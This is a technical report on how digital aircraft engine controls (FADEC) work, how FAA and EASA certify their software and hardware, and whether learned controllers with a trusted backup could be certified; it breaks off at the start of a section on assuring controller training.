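# Certifying digital aircraft engine controls, and whether a backup controller could make learned controllers certifiable

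## How a digital engine control works and what it falls back on

A full-authority digital engine control, or FADEC, is the computer, with its sensors and actuators, that controls an aircraft engine over its whole range of thrust. The pilot moves a throttle lever, and the FADEC works out how much fuel to burn while keeping the engine from overspeeding, overheating or stalling. The pilot has no manual override. Aviation regulators approve the software even though it can reach far more states than anyone could test. The regulators most relevant to this report are the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA).

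Engineers are now trying out controllers whose behaviour comes partly from training on data, rather than entirely from equations and tables written by a designer. The usual approval methods fit such controllers badly. One common proposal is to keep a simple, trusted controller in reserve and switch to it if the learned one misbehaves. Most jet engines today have no mechanical control to fall back on if the computer fails. The usual airliner FADEC instead has two electronic channels, each a complete path from sensors through computer to actuator drive.

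### From the throttle to the fuel valve

Suppose a pilot breaks off a landing and pushes the throttle from idle to full thrust. The engine is a turbofan, in which a large fan at the front drives most of the air around the engine's core. This bypass air produces most of the thrust. The rest of the air goes through the compressors, burns with fuel and spins the turbines, which drive the compressors and the fan. *Aircraft Turbine Engine Control Research at NASA Glenn Research Center* (Garg, 2013) describes the control logic of such an engine. The logic processes the throttle movement in four steps.

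1. The computer reads the lever position as a demand for thrust and converts it into a target for something it can measure. This is either the fan speed or the engine pressure ratio (EPR), which is the pressure at the turbine exit divided by the pressure at the fan inlet.
2. It compares the target with the measured value and turns the difference into a fuel-flow command.
3. The protection logic compares that command with a set of limits, and raises or lowers it where necessary.
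4. The final command moves the metering valve, whose position sets how much fuel reaches the combustor.

More fuel makes hotter gas, the turbine then delivers more torque than the compressor absorbs, and the shaft speeds up. For an engine with a single shaft, Grasev (2025), in *Identification and Optimal Nonlinear Control of Turbojet Engine Using Koopman Eigenfunction Model*, writes this as

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = \frac{30}{\pi I}\left(\eta_m \Gamma_t - \Gamma_c\right)$$

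where $N$ is the shaft speed in revolutions per minute, $I$ the shaft's moment of inertia, $\Gamma_t$ and $\Gamma_c$ the torques of turbine and compressor, and $\eta_m$ a mechanical efficiency close to 1. The sensors pick up the new speed and the loop runs again, until the fan reaches its target.

The control uses fan speed as a proxy for thrust because nobody can measure thrust directly in flight. Fan speed is a good proxy because so much of the thrust comes from the fan's bypass air, but the relationship changes as the engine ages. Blades erode and the gaps around them widen, so an old engine produces slightly less thrust than a new one at the same fan speed. The manufacturer still has to guarantee a minimum thrust at each throttle setting for the engine's whole certified life.

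NASA has therefore experimented with controlling an estimate of thrust. Schierman, Neal and colleagues, in *Runtime Assurance Protection for Advanced Turbofan Engine Control*, describe a version that uses a Kalman filter. This statistical method combines a model of the engine with its sensor readings and can retune itself as the engine ages. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A hybrid onboard model for aero-engine direct thrust predictive control*, put a deep neural network into the onboard model for a similar purpose. Estimating quantities that sensors cannot measure is one of the more obvious uses for learning in an engine control.

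### The limits on fuel flow

Left to itself, the fan-speed loop could wreck the engine. At idle, with a full-thrust target, the difference in step 2 is enormous and the loop commands a flood of fuel. The shafts are heavy and take seconds to speed up, so the airflow and the shaft speeds fall out of step and the air strikes the compressor blades at the wrong angle. If the mismatch is bad enough the compressor stalls, or surges, which means that the airflow through it reverses. The protection logic exists to prevent this and a few other kinds of damage:

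- A ceiling on fan speed and core speed keeps the rotating parts within their structural strength.
- A ceiling on the temperature at the turbine inlet keeps the first turbine parts from softening. Designers set it lower still to slow down fatigue and give the engine an acceptable life.
- The acceleration limit caps fuel while the engine is speeding up. Its main purpose is to prevent compressor stall, and it also spares the rotor some stress.
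- The deceleration limit sets a floor under fuel while the engine is slowing down, since too little fuel lets the flame in the combustor blow out. It also guards against stall, to which the low-pressure compressor is prone when the engine slows.

Two of these quantities, the turbine inlet temperature and the margin to stall, are beyond direct measurement as well. A typical engine carries six or seven control sensors, because few survive the heat and vibration. Designers use a proxy: the ratio of fuel flow to the pressure of the air entering the combustor, $W_f/P_{s30}$, which follows both margins closely. The acceleration and deceleration limits are tables that give the highest and lowest permitted ratio at each core speed. Multiplying by the measured pressure turns them into fuel flows, and the logic then takes the lower of two numbers and the higher of two others:

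$$W_f = \max\left(W_{dec},\ \min\left(W_{fan},\ W_{acc}\right)\right)$$

Here $W_{fan}$ is the command from the fan-speed loop, $W_{acc}$ is the acceleration limit and $W_{dec}$ is the deceleration limit. As a made-up example, suppose the loop commands 2 kilograms of fuel per second, the acceleration limit is 1.2 and the deceleration limit is 0.3. The engine gets 1.2. As the engine speeds up, the combustor pressure rises and the acceleration limit rises with it. Once the loop's command is below that limit, it sets the fuel flow again. A further comparison then applies the remaining limits, such as maximum core speed.

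Engineers test this with a "burst and chop", in which they move the throttle abruptly from idle to full, then back to idle a few seconds later. In a simulated example that Garg reproduces, the fan-speed loop was in control most of the time. The fuel ratio hit its upper limit during the burst and its lower limit during the chop, and no other limit took effect.

The protection logic runs all the time and engages in ordinary flying. Schierman and colleagues stress that it does so whichever controller is upstream of it. Whatever fuel flow a faulty controller commands, the engine receives one inside the limits. This protection is valuable, but a command within every limit can still produce the wrong thrust.

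Engines usually have an additional safeguard against overspeed, because a rotor that spins too fast can burst. The FAA's advisory circular AC 33.28-3, *Guidance Material For 14 CFR § 33.28, Engine Control Systems* (2014), describes the normal solution as an independent protection system, so that a runaway requires two separate faults, one that drives the speed up and another that disables the protection.

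### From cams and springs to two computers

The first jet engines did all this without electronics. A hydromechanical control computes fuel flow with cams, springs and fluid pressure. Early ones metered fuel in proportion to the gap between the set shaft speed and the actual speed, much as in step 2 above. When General Electric tested its J47 engine in 1948, the main fuel control was hydromechanical, and vacuum tubes controlled only the afterburner.

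In the early 1970s, electronic units began to supervise engine controls by calculating speed and temperature targets, while hydromechanical parts still metered the fuel. In the early 1980s, NASA, the US Air Force and the engine maker Pratt & Whitney tested a digital control on an F100 engine, first in an altitude chamber and then on 30 flights of an F-15 fighter. Garg credits that programme with bringing digital control to military engines and eventually FADEC to airliners. Before FADEC, pilots had to keep their throttle movements within cleared limits for the flight condition or risk stalling the engine. With FADEC, they can move the throttle however they like.

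Each stage of this history survives in the list of control systems that the FAA circular covers:

| Architecture | What normally sets the fuel flow | What remains if the electronics fail |
|---|---|---|
| Hydromechanical | Cams, springs and fluid pressure | No electronics to lose |
| Hydromechanical with an electronic supervisor of limited authority | The hydromechanical unit, to electronic targets | The hydromechanical unit, without the supervisor |
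| One full-authority electronic channel with hydromechanical backup | The electronic channel | The hydromechanical backup |
| Two full-authority channels without backup | One of the two channels | The other channel |
| Three full-authority channels, or two and a voter | The channels together | The channels that still agree |

The usual airliner FADEC is the fourth kind. SAE, the engineering standards body, limited AIR5924B, its information report on installing FADEC systems, to dual-channel designs because most current engines for transport aircraft have them. Early digital controls often had a mechanical backup, a pilot override or both, which may be why people still expect one.

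The recorded reasons for moving away from hydromechanical control are mostly size, weight and cost. Engines acquired movable vanes, bleed valves and variable nozzles, and each added variable required more machinery, until the units became impractically big, heavy and expensive. Reliability was not the complaint, and *Sensor Failure Detection for Jet Engines* (Merrill, 1988) calls the hydromechanical controls of the day highly reliable. Garg and Merrill both discuss hydromechanical units as the main control, so extending the argument to a backup is an inference, though it seems a fairly safe one. A backup that could accelerate a modern turbofan hard without surging it would need much of the same machinery, and would add weight while sitting unused almost all the time.

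The rules also give little reason to carry a backup. The FAA requires that a fully working system tolerate any single electrical or electronic fault without losing thrust control. Keeping thrust control roughly means that the pilot can still reach 90% of rated thrust and adjust it. Strict compliance might require three channels or perfect fault detection. In practice, the FAA accepts two channels, or one channel and a backup, as "essentially single fault tolerant" because of their service record.

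### What happens after a fault

People use "backup" and "reversion" for several different events, and arguments about learned controllers go wrong when they slide from one to another.

The mildest fallback is a channel change. When one channel detects a fault in itself or loses power, the other takes over with the same control laws and full capability. The FAA circular explicitly excludes this from its definition of a backup mode when the two channels are identical. A channel change protects against hardware failures, but if both channels run the same software, they share its design errors, and switching between them does not help.

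In an alternate electronic mode, the computer is still in charge but uses a simpler control law, often because a sensor has failed. *High Reliability Engine Control Demonstrated for Aircraft Engines*, a NASA abstract, describes a "safety mode" in the dual-redundant controls typical of short-haul aircraft. This mode takes over after a sensor failure and typically leaves the engine's performance severely degraded until mechanics replace the part. The programme behind the abstract used a neural network to validate sensor readings, aiming to keep the normal control law running through the failure. Schierman and colleagues also use an alternate electronic mode, with a conventional EPR controller implemented entirely in software as their trusted fallback.

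Mechanical reversion hands the engine to a hydromechanical or manual control that works without the computer. The FAA's guidance and EASA's *AMC 20-3B Certification of Engines Equipped with Electronic Engine Control Systems* (2020) both allow a fault to freeze the fuel flow at its last value ("fail-fixed") until the pilot engages the backup and can adjust power again. This must not demand exceptional skill or too much of the crew's attention. The regulators can also accept a rudimentary backup, for example on a twin-engined helicopter, where the pilot can leave the affected engine at a steady setting and fly with the other one.

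The last resort is to shut the engine down. If the aircraft has another engine running, this is often far from the worst outcome, and it can be better than a fallback that keeps the engine running at the wrong power. The FAA warns that a large unwanted increase in thrust, or a strong oscillation, may be more severe than a shutdown, and that high thrust with no response to the throttle may be catastrophic in some phases of flight.

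When control switches between channels or modes, the engine must not exceed its operating limits, surge, stall or swing unacceptably in thrust, and the crew must get a warning if they need to act or to know about the change. The manufacturer has to declare how much the thrust will change and how long that takes. Because a backup mode can sit idle for years and fail without anyone noticing, routine tests or monitoring must show that it would be available when needed. For backups with reduced capability, both regulators consider fewer than one transfer per 20,000 engine flight hours acceptable. A fault that the backup covers safely does not count as a loss of thrust control.

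### What a learned controller would do

The acceleration limit is a natural place to try learning, because designers set it for the worst case. An engine near the end of its life has less margin to stall than a new one, and the same table has to be safe for both, so a new engine accelerates more slowly than it could. In *Transient Optimization of a Gas Turbine Engine*, a study from NASA's Glenn Research Center, Kratz tries to recover some of that lost performance. The work was done entirely in simulation, on a model of a conceptual engine for a single-aisle airliner with technology expected around 2035. The study reports two gains, only one of which comes from learning.

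The larger gain came from offline optimisation. A genetic algorithm, a search method that produces new candidates from the best of the previous generation, worked on a population of 45 fuel-flow profiles for 50 to 200 generations, testing each in a simulated acceleration. The score depended on how much of the distance between the compressor's steady running line and its stall line the acceleration used up. An acceleration at sea level used 38.4% of that distance with the original limits and 25.8% with a new table derived from the search, in practically the same time. Kratz's abstract reports a 31% reduction, though the two figures give 33%. However, the peak turbine inlet temperature rose by about 21 °C in a take-off at reduced thrust, and a second search that also penalised temperature lost part of the improvement. The result is an ordinary table, which engineers could inspect and test before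 any engine used it.

Learning enters when the table changes in service. Kratz prepared a ladder of acceleration tables, from a conservative one suited to a worn-out engine up to an aggressive one suited to a new engine. After each acceleration a learning algorithm can do one of three things: move a step up the ladder, stay, or move a step down. The method is Q-learning, which keeps a running score $Q(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, the state here being the table in force, and updates it by

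$$Q(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{old}(s,a) + \alpha\left(R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right)$$

$R$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the table now in use, and $a'$ is any action available from there. The learning rate $\alpha$ was 0.9, so new experience counted far more than old, and $\gamma$, which weights future rewards, was 0.7. The reward was +1 for a faster response, −3 for a slower one, −5 for breaching a preset line of compressor pressure, and +3 for moving back towards the line from beyond it.

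On a simulated new engine, the algorithm moved up to the seventh table and stayed there, because the more aggressive tables crossed the pressure line. The thrust response time was 3.37 seconds, 11.8% shorter than the 3.82 seconds with the conservative table for an engine at the end of its life. Kratz then aged the engine to mid-life without telling the algorithm. It moved back to the sixth table, and the response slowed from 3.68 to 3.76 seconds. Recomputing the tables for an older engine saved only another 0.02 seconds. The offline search had already built all the tables, so the learning only chose which one to use and when to switch to a less aggressive one.

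This is a very cautious use of learning. The algorithm cannot produce fuel commands of its own, and it can always return to the original table, which Kratz suggests would count in its favour at certification. It is riskier in one respect, because it adjusts the acceleration limit, which would trim the mistakes of a learned controller placed upstream of the protection logic. Its safety therefore depends on the ladder and the pressure line. The algorithm also finds that line by crossing it, which is harmless in a simulation. The test assumed an exact digital twin, meaning a computer model that matches the individual engine perfectly. Kratz lists many complications a real system would have to handle, including heat soaking into the metal, varying power drawn off for the aircraft, and the unsolved problem of judging a compressor's stall margin from sensor data. A further difficulty is that this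 controller would keep changing in service, whereas most proposals for learned controllers freeze the controller before use.

Other recent work gives the learned part a larger role, also in simulation. Grasev's 2025 turbojet controller uses a model fitted to operating data, which came from another simulation because measurements from a real engine were not available. *Koopman-Based Nonlinear Identification and Model Predictive Control of a Turbofan Engine* (Grasev, 2026) extends the approach to an engine with two shafts and two controls, fuel flow and nozzle area. The fitted model describes the engine's nonlinear behaviour in new coordinates that make it nearly linear. The controller uses this model to predict the engine's behaviour over the next moments and choose the best sequence of commands, with limits on rotor acceleration and turbine temperature as constraints in the optimisation.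 The fitted functions stay fixed after training.

*An In-situ Solid Fuel Ramjet Thrust Monitoring and Regulation Framework* (DeBoskey, Oveissi and colleagues, 2025) goes further by letting the controller learn while it runs, using a neural network's estimate of thrust. The engine is a ramjet, which has no compressor or turbine to protect, and the results are again numerical. *A Supervised Machine-Learning Approach For Turboshaft Engine Dynamic Modeling* (2025) uses real data from an extensive set of test flights of a Leonardo AW189 helicopter prototype to train neural networks that predict the engine's torque but do not control the engine.

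A successful test-stand run does not ensure that a control method will be adopted. In the 1980s NASA built software that detected a failed engine sensor and substituted an estimate from a model of the engine. In an altitude chamber, the software ran an F100 engine through its full power range with a sensor failed. Some of its fault-detection logic was later used in FADECs. As of Garg's 2013 account, the full method had not been, partly because it needed too much computing power and partly because it is hard to certify an engine control that relies on a model's estimate in place of a measurement.

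## How regulators approve engine software that cannot be fully tested

Regulators don't approve engine controls by testing every case, because there are too many. Suppose a FADEC reads six sensors and converts each reading to one of 4,096 values. The readings can combine in about 5 × 10²¹ ways, and a rig that tried a million combinations a second would need 150 million years to test them all. That count leaves out anything the software stores from one moment to the next, such as which sensors it has rejected as faulty.

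What regulators accept instead is an argument in several parts. In the United States the manufacturer has to satisfy 14 CFR § 33.28, a section of the federal rules for engines. In Europe it has to satisfy CS-E 50, the matching paragraph of EASA's certification specifications. Under either text it must show five things:

1. The control performs its intended function in all the conditions the manufacturer declares.
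2. It changes channels and modes without upsetting the engine.
3. No single electrical or electronic fault takes away control of thrust.
4. A system safety assessment has identified the harmful faults and predicted how often they will occur.
5. The developers built the software by an approved method, with a rigour that matches what the software does.

The first four steps deal mostly with parts that break. Mistakes in the software fall under the fifth, which contains no failure rate.

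Two guidance documents, the FAA's AC 33.28-3 and EASA's AMC 20-3B, explain how to comply. Neither is binding, so a manufacturer can propose a different method, including a different way of developing software, if it can persuade the regulator to accept it.

### How two sets of rules became one

The American and European rules used to differ. The FAA's *Task 16* (1998), a notice asking an advisory committee to reconcile them, listed the main differences. European regulators expected an electronic control to make the aircraft at least as safe and reliable as a hydromechanical control would. The American rules set no reliability level and required only that failures not lead to unsafe conditions. The FAA also had no guidance of its own, which had caused difficulty in certification programmes.

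The FAA introduced the present § 33.28 ten years later in *Airworthiness Standards; Engine Control System Requirements* (2008). It follows CS-E 50 closely and applies to every kind of engine control, whereas the old section covered only electrical and electronic ones. The European aim remains in EASA's *AMC 20-1A Certification of Aircraft Propulsion Systems Equipped with Electronic Control Systems* (2020), and FAA guidance now has much the same aim. This standard compares electronic controls with hydromechanical ones. Engineers could count the failures of hydromechanical controls over decades of service, but a new FADEC has no service record when it is certified.

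Little of this has changed recently. The latest amendment listed in EASA's *CS-E Engines* is Amendment 8 of April 2025, which deals with endurance testing and the overhaul intervals of piston engines. Amendment 6, in 2020, dealt with cybersecurity, and EASA's *CS-E — Amendment 8* (2025) refers to protection of information systems under CS-E 50(l). The FAA lists its 2014 circular as active, but in December 2023 SAE published new editions of two guides the circular cites, ARP4754 on aircraft system development and ARP4761 on safety assessment.

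### Showing that the control does its job

The manufacturer first tests the software together with the rest of the control system, on a complete engine or on a rig that simulates the system. The control has to keep the engine within its limits as atmospheric conditions change, let the pilot adjust thrust finely enough, and avoid unacceptable oscillations. The FAA also looks for "inversions", where pushing the thrust lever forward reduces thrust, and for stretches of lever travel that have no effect.

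The control must also withstand heat, vibration, lightning and strong radio fields. Under EASA's criteria for the lightning and radio tests, the control fails if thrust changes by more than 3% of take-off thrust for more than two seconds, if the control switches to another channel or mode, or if it gives the crew a false warning that could prompt the wrong action.

Every control mode needs some evidence, but the amount depends on whether an aircraft may take off in that mode. If takeoff is allowed, the engine must meet the certification test criteria in that mode, including those for rain, hail and bird ingestion. In a mode meant only for completing a flight already under way, the engine need not meet all of these criteria, provided the manuals for the installer and the crew describe the limitations.

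The manufacturer has to predict how often a change of mode will happen and support the prediction with endurance tests, reliability tests or service experience on similar equipment. Simulation is often enough to show that the engine stays under control during the change. This is harder to simulate for helicopters, and the regulators expect flight tests where analysis is not enough.

### How often the hardware may fail

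The central measure for hardware is loss of thrust control (LOTC), also called loss of power control on engines that drive a propeller or rotor. Thrust control is lost if the system can no longer vary thrust between idle and 90% of the rated maximum, or can no longer accelerate and decelerate the engine as the handling rules require. Severe thrust oscillation also counts, although regulators have accepted swings of less than 10% of take-off thrust, peak to peak, when only one engine has them. Swings of any size count if a control fault causes them and they lead the crew to shut the engine down.

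The FAA and EASA give the same targets:

| Engine | Power the pilot must still be able to reach | Acceptable rate of LOTC events |
|---|---|---|
| Turbine, aeroplane | 90% of maximum rated thrust or power | 1 per 100,000 engine flight hours |
| Turbine, helicopter | 90% of maximum rated power at the flight condition | 1 per 100,000 engine flight hours |
| Piston, one electronic function such as fuel control | 85% of maximum rated power | 15 per million engine flight hours |
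| Piston, three or more such functions | 85% of maximum rated power | 45 per million engine flight hours, or 1 per 22,222 |

These numbers are guidance, and a manufacturer can argue for different ones by comparing its system with existing systems in similar aircraft. In 2007, the business-jet maker Sino Swearingen pointed out that different classes of aircraft need different reliability, and the FAA replied that it would put suitable rates in the advisory material rather than in the rule.

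Regulators based the piston threshold on the power lost when a magneto fails. A conventional piston engine has two magnetos to fire its spark plugs, and the failure of one can reduce its power by up to 15%. Regulators had long accepted that loss, so in meetings with industry in 2000 they settled on 85%. The Certification Management Team's *Single Fault Tolerance and LOPC in Electric Engines* (2023), a joint paper by the Brazilian, European, American and Canadian authorities, describes this history and explains why losses below 10% matter little on a large twin-engined aircraft, which can continue its take-off on one engine once it has passed a certain speed. Small aircraft have less power to spare, so the meetings also limited piston-engine power losses of between 5% and 15% to one per 2,000 hours.

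Electric engines fit these definitions badly, because a single electronic failure can disable the motor as well as its control. The joint paper proposes new emergency power ratings for an electric engine after a single fault. These would apply at first only to light single-engined aircraft. A fault would not count as a loss of power control if the engine could still deliver the rated emergency power and the aircraft could fly on and land safely with it. The authorities left the acceptable rates for a later edition.

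To show that a design meets its target, engineers start with failure rates for the parts, then combine them in a fault tree or a Markov model, which tracks how the system moves from one degraded state to another. They have to adjust the failure rates when conditions are harsher than a part is rated for. EASA notes that commercial electronic parts are typically rated for 0 to 70 °C, industrial parts for −40 to 85 °C, and military parts for −54 to 125 °C.

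The requirement to tolerate single faults applies in addition to the target, but the word "essentially" in it allows some simple circuits to have no duplicate if they are reliable enough. According to EASA's *Comment Response Document (CRD) to Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 04-2005*, Britain's Civil Aviation Authority objected that electronic controls had become too complex for anyone to establish and test every way they might fail. It argued that letting one fault take away thrust control therefore assumed more confidence in the analysis than was justified. EASA did not accept the objection, replying only that the passage was meant to explain the word "essentially". The objection is fair, and the regulators' best answer to it is still the service record.

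### What the safety assessment adds

Many faults can do harm without causing a loss of thrust control (LOTC). The safety assessment has to cover these too, including faults that the control fails to detect. For example, a display that wrongly reads zero oil pressure may lead the crew to shut down a healthy engine. The manufacturer can leave this fault out of its LOTC count if the operating instructions tell the crew to ignore the reading when oil quantity and temperature look normal, but not if the fault also corrupts either of those readings.

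The regulators set stricter limits on faults that cause larger changes in thrust. During take-off, an undetected fault that alters a turbine engine's thrust by less than 3% is generally acceptable. For larger changes that still fall short of LOTC, the FAA recommends a rate of around one per 100,000 hours or less, while EASA asks for one per 10,000 hours or less. The two texts rarely differ this much. The limits partly reflect what pilots can notice, and pilots report that a difference in thrust between engines becomes apparent at about 10%.

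The limit for overspeed is much stricter because a burst rotor can do damage beyond the engine. The chance of an uncontrolled overspeed combined with a failure of the protection system must be below one in 100 million per flight hour. The protection system should fail less than once in 10,000 hours. If the two faults are independent and crews or automatic tests find a failed protection system promptly, the rest of the control can cause an overspeed about once in 10,000 hours and the combined probability will still meet the limit.

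That calculation depends on how often the overspeed protection is tested. If the protection fails unnoticed, one more fault can cause an overspeed. General Electric wanted to set the test frequency according to the design, but the FAA insisted on at least one test per engine start and stop.

Approval also depends on whether failures are independent. The FAA warns that false assumptions of independence are a leading reason safety analyses reach invalid conclusions. Engineers have to look for physical events that could disable two components at once, such as a fire, a burst hot-air duct, leaking fluid, or a mechanic using a bundle of wires as a handhold.

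An engine certificate does not establish that the engine is safe on a particular aircraft. The engine maker may not yet know which aircraft will use it, so it records its assumptions about electrical power, air data and the required software level. The aircraft maker has to check these assumptions later, and a certified engine can turn out to be unsuitable for installation.

### Taking off with a known fault

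Time-limited dispatch lets an airline fly for a set period with a known fault in the redundant parts of the engine control, and then requires a repair. The airline therefore doesn't have to cancel a flight because one of two channels has failed. According to Prescott and Andrews, the practice began after FADEC arrived on airliners in the 1980s. The FAA announced a policy on it in *Policy for Time Limited Dispatch (TLD) of Engines* (2001), and SAE's *ARP5107C Guidelines for Time-Limited-Dispatch (TLD) Analysis for Electronic Engine Control Systems* (2018) gives methods for the analysis.

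The idea is to average over the time that engines spend in each condition:

$$\bar r = (1-f)\,r_{full} + f\,r_{fault}$$

Here $f$ is the fraction of flying time with one channel out of action, and $r_{full}$ and $r_{fault}$ are the LOTC rates without and with that fault. As a made-up example, suppose each channel fails 50 times per million hours, and faults that defeat both channels at once occur 5 times per million hours. With both channels working, the LOTC rate is about 5 per million hours. With only one working, it is 55, more than five times the turbine target of 10. Since each engine has two channels, single-channel failures occur 100 times per million hours. If mechanics always repair a failed channel after 150 flight hours, the engines spend about 1.5% of their time on one channel, and the average LOTC rate is 5.75 per million hours. The fleet average meets the target, although the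 few engines flying on one channel at any given time exceed it.

Two requirements apply regardless of the average. In every condition in which the manufacturer allows take-off, no single further failure may have a hazardous effect on the engine, and an uncontrolled overspeed must still require two independent faults. An airline can therefore postpone repairing a spare channel, but it could not use the average to justify flying without overspeed protection.

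### Why software gets a level and not a probability

All these calculations assume that failures are random. Connectors corrode and transistors burn out at different times in different units of the same design. Engineers can therefore estimate a failure rate by dividing the number of failures in many units by the total hours of operation. If failures are independent, engineers can multiply their probabilities to find the chance that they occur together. The Certification Management Team likewise describes single-fault tolerance as a way to accommodate random component failures.

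Software does not wear out. Its errors are present in every copy from the day of delivery, and each causes a failure whenever certain inputs arrive in a certain order. Developers could in principle estimate how often this will happen, but they would correct any error they knew about, and establishing a very low failure rate for unknown errors would take an impossibly long run of failure-free testing.

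Duplicating channels or engines also doesn't protect against a software error they share. If each engine on a twin-engined aircraft loses thrust control once per 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, the chance of losing control of both in the same hour is one in 10 billion. But if the cause is a software error triggered by an unusual combination of altitude and temperature, the failures aren't independent, because both engines are running the same program in the same air. The two probabilities then can't be multiplied.

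The FAA assumes that a failure in engine-control software always has at least a "major" effect, because engines running identical software can share a fault, and one error could remove the thrust of every engine on the aircraft. It says that turbine-engine software normally has to be developed to level A, the most rigorous design assurance level. A manufacturer can try to show that level B or C is enough, but has to agree this with the aircraft maker and the regulator. For piston engines, the minimum is level C. EASA likewise notes that errors common to several engines may determine the level. Thrust stuck high on a single engine could also justify a high level.

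The FAA has not required different software in each channel where developers meet level A. The usual FADEC therefore has little in its architecture, apart from independent overspeed protection, to catch an error in the shared control software. The main defence is the care taken in writing and checking that software.

Engines can share air data as well as software. If they all take it from the same aircraft computer, one wrong reading can reach every engine, so each control must detect and tolerate a single failure of that data. Signals from one engine to another should generally not be able to reduce thrust by more than 3%. The throttle command is an exception because a control may be unable to distinguish a mistaken lever movement from an intended one. The control therefore follows the command, and the aircraft maker must show that the system sending it is safe.

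### Building software to DO-178C

Nearly all developers of airborne software follow the standard DO-178C. RTCA, an American standards body, published it in 2011, and its European counterpart EUROCAE publishes the same text as ED-12C. The FAA's engine circular refers to AC 20-115C for how to use DO-178C. In 2017 the FAA replaced AC 20-115C with AC 20-115D, which also recognises the standard.

The standard mainly sets objectives and leaves developers considerable freedom in how to meet them. A small made-up function shows the steps. The software must close the fuel valve when the protection is armed and either of two speed sensors reads above the limit.

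Developers first write plans and agree on them with the regulator before doing most of the work. They then write high-level requirements that describe what the software does, including which sensors it reads, what speed limit it applies, and how many milliseconds it has to command the valve. They refine these into low-level requirements detailed enough for a programmer to write code without further information. Sometimes a design choice adds a requirement that doesn't come from a higher-level one, such as a filter to remove noise from the speed signal. The developers must report these additions to the safety engineers, since a filter that delays the signal also delays the shutdown.

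The next step is traceability, which means linking every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. The links must work in both directions, so that engineers can start from the requirements to find any that nobody implemented, or start from the code to find any that serves no requirement. They must then remove the unneeded code or explain why it is there.

Reviewers check each product against the one before it. They ask whether the requirements are accurate, consistent and testable, whether the code matches them, and whether the program will always finish its calculations in the time available. For some objectives, a suitable tool or someone other than the person who did the work must check it.

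The tests are based on the requirements rather than the code, because tests written to match the code would pass even if the programmer had misread a requirement. Testers also try abnormal inputs, such as a sensor reading outside its possible range. The developers then measure how much of the code the tests have exercised. If the tests never reached some of the code, the developers look for a missing test, a missing requirement or code that should not exist.

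Throughout the project, the developers control versions and keep records, and auditors check that they have followed their own plans. At the end, the developers give the regulator a summary of what they did and which problems remain open.

The level determines how many of the standard's objectives apply:

| Level | Worst effect of an error | Objectives | Of which with independence | Code coverage required |
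|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Statements, decisions, and modified condition/decision coverage |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Statements and decisions |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Statements |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | None |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 | None |

The requirements increase most between levels D and C, where developers first have to write and check detailed requirements and examine the code itself. Level A involves mostly the same work as level B, but it adds two objectives and requires independent checking of 12 more. One of the added objectives is to meet the stricter coverage measure, and the other is to check any machine code that the compiler added and that corresponds to nothing in the source.

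One of DO-178C's supplements, DO-333, covers formal methods, which let developers replace some reviews and tests with mathematical proof. Programmable chips can contain design errors, just as software can, so § 33.28 requires comparable discipline for them. The usual standard is DO-254.

Regulators apply the same rigour to later changes. The FAA normally classes a change to engine-control software as a major design change. User-modifiable software, which an airline could alter without the regulator's review, has generally not been accepted in engine controls. An acceleration table that adjusts itself in service, like the one in Kratz's simulated engine, would be hard to reconcile with this practice.

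### What full coverage leaves unproved

Modified condition/decision coverage, usually MC/DC, is the most demanding of the coverage measures. A condition is a single true-or-false item, and a decision is the whole expression built from such items. The fuel-valve function contains one decision, "A and (B or C)":

- A: the protection is armed.
- B: the first sensor reads above the speed limit.
- C: the second sensor reads above the speed limit.

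Statement coverage needs only one test, in which the decision comes out true and the program runs the instruction to close the valve. Decision coverage needs a second test, in which the decision comes out false. For MC/DC, the tests must also show that each condition can change the result on its own while the others stay fixed. Four tests are enough:

| Test | A | B | C | Close the valve? | What the test shows |
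|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | False | Yes | Starting point |
| 2 | False | True | False | No | With test 1: A matters |
| 3 | True | False | False | No | With test 1: B matters |
| 4 | True | False | True | Yes | With test 3: C matters |

Three conditions have only eight combinations, so MC/DC saves few tests here, but the saving grows quickly with the number of conditions. A decision with ten independent conditions has 1,024 combinations, and MC/DC can need as few as 11 tests.

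The extra tests can catch mistakes that tests with complete decision coverage miss. Suppose the programmer forgot both sensors and wrote a program that closes the valve whenever the protection is armed. Tests 1 and 2 would pass and give complete decision coverage, but test 3 would expose the mistake. If the programmer forgot only the second sensor, test 4 would expose it.

But suppose the programmer wrote "either B or C, but not both". All four tests pass and MC/DC is complete, yet the valve stays open when the engine really does overspeed and both sensors report it. Only the combination with all three conditions true would reveal the error, and it is not among the four. A sensible tester working from the requirement would probably include that combination, but MC/DC does not require it. This is why DO-178C treats coverage as a check on requirements-based testing and not as a substitute for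 it.

Tests that meet the coverage requirement can also miss a wrong number. Condition B might compare the speed with 150% of its normal maximum when the requirement specifies 105%. Tests at 50% and 200% would make the condition false and true, as the measure requires, but only a test between 105% and 150% would find the error. Much of an engine control is arithmetic with few decisions, and a neural network is an extreme case. The four tests also don't cover the order of events, such as a sensor failing just as the protection arms, or the way one decision affects another a few cycles later.

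The worst gap is in the requirements. If nobody specified what should happen when both speed sensors fail, there will be no code or test for that case, and checking that the tests run every line of the program won't reveal the omission. The FAA says that hidden design faults typically come from incomplete or inaccurate requirements. Reviews and safety assessments are meant to catch these, but they also depend on somebody thinking of the case.

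### What the certificate claims

An approved engine control comes with a predicted hardware failure rate, evidence that the architecture survives nearly all single electrical faults, and a record showing that the software developers followed a disciplined process. There is no measured failure rate for the software. DO-178C warns against inferring one from a software level, so level A does not mean one failure in a billion hours or any other rate. The FAA accepts that a manufacturer may be unable to establish with certainty that its software is free of errors. Developers meet the requirement to minimise errors by using an approved method at the right level.

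A manufacturer can therefore predict that it will meet the target of one loss of thrust control (LOTC) event per 100,000 hours without predicting anything about its software. The analysis before certification assigns no rate to software errors, although an error that takes away a pilot's control of thrust in service still counts as an LOTC event in the fleet's record.

Regulators also draw confidence from the service record of existing controls, but that record is for software that people wrote to detailed requirements, then traced and tested against them. A manufacturer with a learned controller could reuse the two channels, the overspeed protection and most of the hardware analysis, but it would still need a replacement for the fifth step.

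## The case for assuring how the controller was trained

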